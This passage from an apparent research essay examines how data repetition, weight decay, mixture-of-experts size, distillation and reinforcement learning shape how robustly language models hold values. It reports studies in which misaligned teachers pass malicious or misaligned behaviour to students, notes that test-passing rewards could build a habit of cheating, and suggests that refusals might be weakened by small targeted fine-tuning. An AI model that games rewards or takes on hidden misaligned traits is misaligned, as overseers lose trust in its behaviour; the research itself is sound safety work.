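That makes the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues more relevant to pretraining. Repeating a document 19 times has much the same effect on the training objective as giving it 19 times the weight, and this kind of reweighting failed on networks large enough to fit every example. Suppose a developer has a thousand good documents about when to break a confidence and repeats them 50 times. A model with spare capacity might learn to recite them and still follow a cruder rule in situations they don't cover. Strong weight decay should make this less likely, because it makes memorization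 harder. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

Strong weight decay could also affect how easily values can be changed. Han and colleagues studied why it makes models easier to fine-tune and found that models with more weight decay overfitted their pretraining data less. A simple linear classifier could also more easily use these models' internal representations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones or identify the topic of a news article. If the same is true of honesty, it might be easier both to teach through fine-tuning and to remove through later training.

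The best weight decay depends on the ratio. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a weight decay of 1.0 gave the best fine-tuned models at 20 tokens per parameter, while 0.3 was best at 140. Well-tuned models with different ratios will therefore usually differ in weight decay too, and a difference in their learned values could come from either.

Developers are more likely to repeat value documents in mid-training than throughout pretraining. Kim and colleagues tested similar repetition with mathematical text, continuing to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens repeated several times. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, slightly better than a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Extra weight decay didn't help here, so this remedy for overfitting in pretraining may not carry over to mid-training.

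The damage from repeating data may also depend on the text mixed with it. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed repeated text with web text that the model saw only once. Repeating academic papers did less damage when they made up a smaller share of the mixture, but repeating code did about the same damage at every share. The researchers suggest that fresh text helps when it resembles the repeated text. Stories and essays about good conduct resemble web text more than code does, so mixing in fresh web text might reduce the damage from repeating them.

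### Sparse models overfit by their total size

Mixture-of-experts (sparse) models are more sensitive to repeated data than ordinary ones. Jha and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary models matched on active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion, and on total amount of training, while varying how much of the data was unique. Eight repetitions did little harm to an ordinary model with 80 million parameters. Sparse models with the same number of active parameters started to get worse at four repetitions, and by 32 they were worse than the ordinary model.

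Total parameters explained the effect of repetition better than active parameters did. A model with 200 million parameters, all active, responded to repetition about as strongly as expected for a size between those of two sparse models, which had 158 million and 244 million total parameters but only 80 million active. Raising training tokens per active parameter from 20 to 80 barely changed the pattern.

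The likely reason is that each expert in a sparse model learns from only a small part of the corpus. The router's choices of experts for each token become stable early in training, so each expert's part of the corpus then stays nearly fixed. If a model uses 4 of its 64 experts for each token, the average expert trains on one token in 16. Tokens per active parameter therefore greatly overstates how much data an expert's parameters receive. For Kimi K2, 15.5 tokens per total parameter is a better guide to the risk of overfitting than 484 per active parameter.

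It is less clear whether total or active parameters matter for values. Total parameters probably determine how many value examples a model can memorize, and they were more closely related to emergent misalignment than active parameters were in Schreiber and Goldstein's models. But a model also has to work out what its values require in a new case, and active parameters may matter for this kind of reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues' models solved more mathematics problems when they used more experts per token, even at the same ratio of total parameters to training data.

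If memorization makes values narrower, a sparse model should generalize worse from repeated value documents than an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters. Strong dropout might prevent this. It let Jha and colleagues' sparse models outperform ordinary ones even after more than 64 repetitions, although they still did not match models trained on fresh data.

How well the values would survive later training is harder to predict. Fine-tuning on legal documents might mostly change the experts that handle legal text and leave the rest alone. But if a few experts produce most refusals, a little training on text routed to them could weaken refusals a lot.

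### Values can come from the teacher

When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the small model's values may depend more on its teacher than on its own ratio of parameters to training data. Askin and colleagues studied this with misaligned teachers, which they made by fine-tuning an aligned model to behave badly at one task in one subject, such as medical advice. Each student started as a copy of the original aligned model and learned from its teacher on harmless prompts.

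They compared three ways of learning. In the simplest, the teacher writes answers and the student imitates them. In another, the student also learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself, and the teacher only rates how likely it finds each token. Training then minimizes the average of

Σ (log p_student − log p_teacher)

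over the tokens of the student's own answers. The student becomes more likely to write what the teacher also considers likely, without ever reading the teacher's text. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rates of misaligned answers were:

| What the student learns from | Varied prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Its own answers, rated by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
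| The teacher's answers and full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers 83.3%. In the second row, where the student wrote its own answers, it became just as misaligned even when the researchers removed the misaligned answers (15–20% of the total) before it could learn from them. This suggests that training did not just amplify a few bad answers.

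Distillation also allows one model to write the answers and another, the teacher, to rate them. A teacher misaligned in medical tutoring made Qwen3-14B misaligned in 52.8% of cases when the student learned from the teacher's own answers, and in 51.7% when the answers came from a model misaligned in sports summaries. When the two models swapped roles, so that the sports model rated the medical model's answers, the figure was 12.8%. The teacher also determined which subjects and tasks were most affected.

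How much misalignment passed to the student depended on the data. Training on mathematics problems passed on much less than training on varied prompts, even with over six times as many problems, but it still passed on some. When the student learned the teacher's probabilities on the standard solutions to the problems, which no misaligned model had written, its misalignment rate rose to 21.8%.

An aligned teacher also brought misaligned students almost back to normal with all three methods. Askin and colleagues suggest that good behaviour transferred better than bad because the models had already been through a lot of safety training.

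### A large teacher and a small student

In those experiments, teacher and student had the same size and pretraining, so their ratios were equal. Developers usually distil a large model into a smaller one, and hidden traits pass less easily between different models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied the reason in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They prompted a teacher to have a trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency to give malicious answers, and had it generate lists of numbers. The trait makes the teacher slightly more likely to produce certain lists. If the trait also makes those lists more likely in the student, the student moves slightly towards the trait each time it trains on one.

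How strongly a single list reflected the trait barely predicted how far it moved the student, with a correlation between 0.05 and 0.27. Over 200 training steps on groups of similar lists, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. If the student is a different model from the teacher, it may not share the teacher's associations, so less of the trait accumulates. Penalizing movement towards the trait also blocked much of the transfer, cutting malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task.

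Opinions can nevertheless pass to smaller models from other families. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B teachers on survey answers typical of one of two groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. The teachers answered 5,000 questions on commonsense puzzles, general knowledge or mathematics, none of which asked for an opinion. The researchers then trained students with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters on those answers. For every teacher method, subject, student and type of question they compared, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'.

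The effect was weakest for Qwen3-1.7B, which had about 21,000 pretraining tokens per parameter, far more than the other two students. Extensive pretraining may have made it harder to influence, but three students from three model families provide only weak evidence for this.

Keeping only a teacher's correct answers may not stop its values from passing to the student. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that distillation from teachers trained either to accept or to avoid harm can shift a student's behaviour, even when the data consist of correct answers to science questions, with no harmful requests or refusals. Developers also can't assume that a student will inherit all of a good teacher's values. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that students can perform well while differing substantially from their teachers, and that compressing a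 model can change its social biases in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

None of this shows how long the student keeps what it learned. If progressive sensitivity applies to values, a small, heavily overtrained student might give the same answers as its teacher on release but lose its values much sooner than the teacher would under further training.

### Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the ratio

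For some models, pretraining is now the smaller part of training. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, the same open checkpoint its predecessor used. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that Cursor's launch graphic attributes about 85% of the model's total computation to Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% was the base model's pretraining, the later stages used 5.7 times as much. Digital Applied reports that post-training also took more computation than pretraining for the earlier Composer 1.5. More generally, Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) compares the resources needed for complete frontier post-training to those of pretraining in early 2023.

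Several models can share one pretraining ratio if they are built on the same base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, any difference in values between those models came from later training.

How much reinforcement learning adds to the data side of the ratio depends on whether one counts the tokens a model generates or the information in its rewards. Suppose a model with Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens uses 5.7 times as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the model could generate and train on about 66 trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per attempt at a task, that is 6.6 billion attempts. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt, or 6.6 billion bits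 in total, while pretraining text provides 15.5 trillion bits if each token contains one bit. Reinforcement learning would therefore involve over four times as many tokens as pretraining but provide less than a two-thousandth as much information by this measure.

We can't predict from either number how far the model's values will move. A rank-1 adapter can change a model's behaviour broadly while storing very little information, and a reward for passing tests could likewise strengthen a general habit of cheating. The change depends more on which behaviour the reward favours and whether the model ever tries the alternatives.

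Liu, Xu and colleagues found evidence that reinforcement learning depends on a model trying alternative answers. They used GRPO, a method in which a model answers each question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing if all its answers are the same. They started from models with political preferences of varying strength and tried to restore a balance between the two parties. A second round of supervised fine-tuning always restored it when the dataset was roughly balanced. For some models with strong preferences, no dataset restored it when the training path included GRPO. Reinforcement learning might therefore leave a firmly held value in place, whether or not it is a good one.

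The order in which a model learned its preferences also affected how robust they were. The researchers took models that ended up favouring Democratic answers and fine-tuned them on Republican ones. After three stages of post-training, 28% of the Democratic answers flipped in models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage, compared with 83% in those that had first leaned Republican. After two stages, the gap was smaller (26% against 37%). This looks like the rebound that Ji and colleagues described, except that the models returned to their first fine-tuning rather than to pretraining. All the models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B and so had the same pretraining ratio, yet their robustness varied up to threefold.

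### Evaluations for existing training runs

Developers could test several of these predictions by adding evaluations to runs they already have or plan:

| Training run | Evaluation to add | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training with repeated documents | Repeat the same value documents 1, 4, 16 or 64 times, then test familiar and unfamiliar dilemmas | If memorization narrows values, only the unfamiliar cases get worse, and sooner in larger models |
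| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B, 32B and 7B | Give all three the same post-training, then fine-tune them on harmless data | If total parameters matter, the sparse model responds like the 32B model; if active ones do, it is closer to the 7B model |
| Distillation into a small model | Use early and late pretraining checkpoints of the student with one teacher | If overtraining weakens values, the later student loses the teacher's values faster |
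| Long reinforcement learning | Run the same value tests and a short, harmless fine-tuning on copies of several checkpoints | Changes in values, or in how easily they are lost, at a fixed pretraining ratio |

The test that takes the least compute may need no new pretraining. Han and colleagues have two sets of 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained at 20 tokens per parameter and the other at 140. The sets share four weight decay settings and were fine-tuned on the same safety examples. Han and colleagues could fine-tune these models again on ordinary mathematics problems, then retest them on the same 100 harmful prompts. The two sets used different learning-rate schedules, which could also affect how much of the safety training they forget, so a clear difference would need a follow-up with matched schedules.
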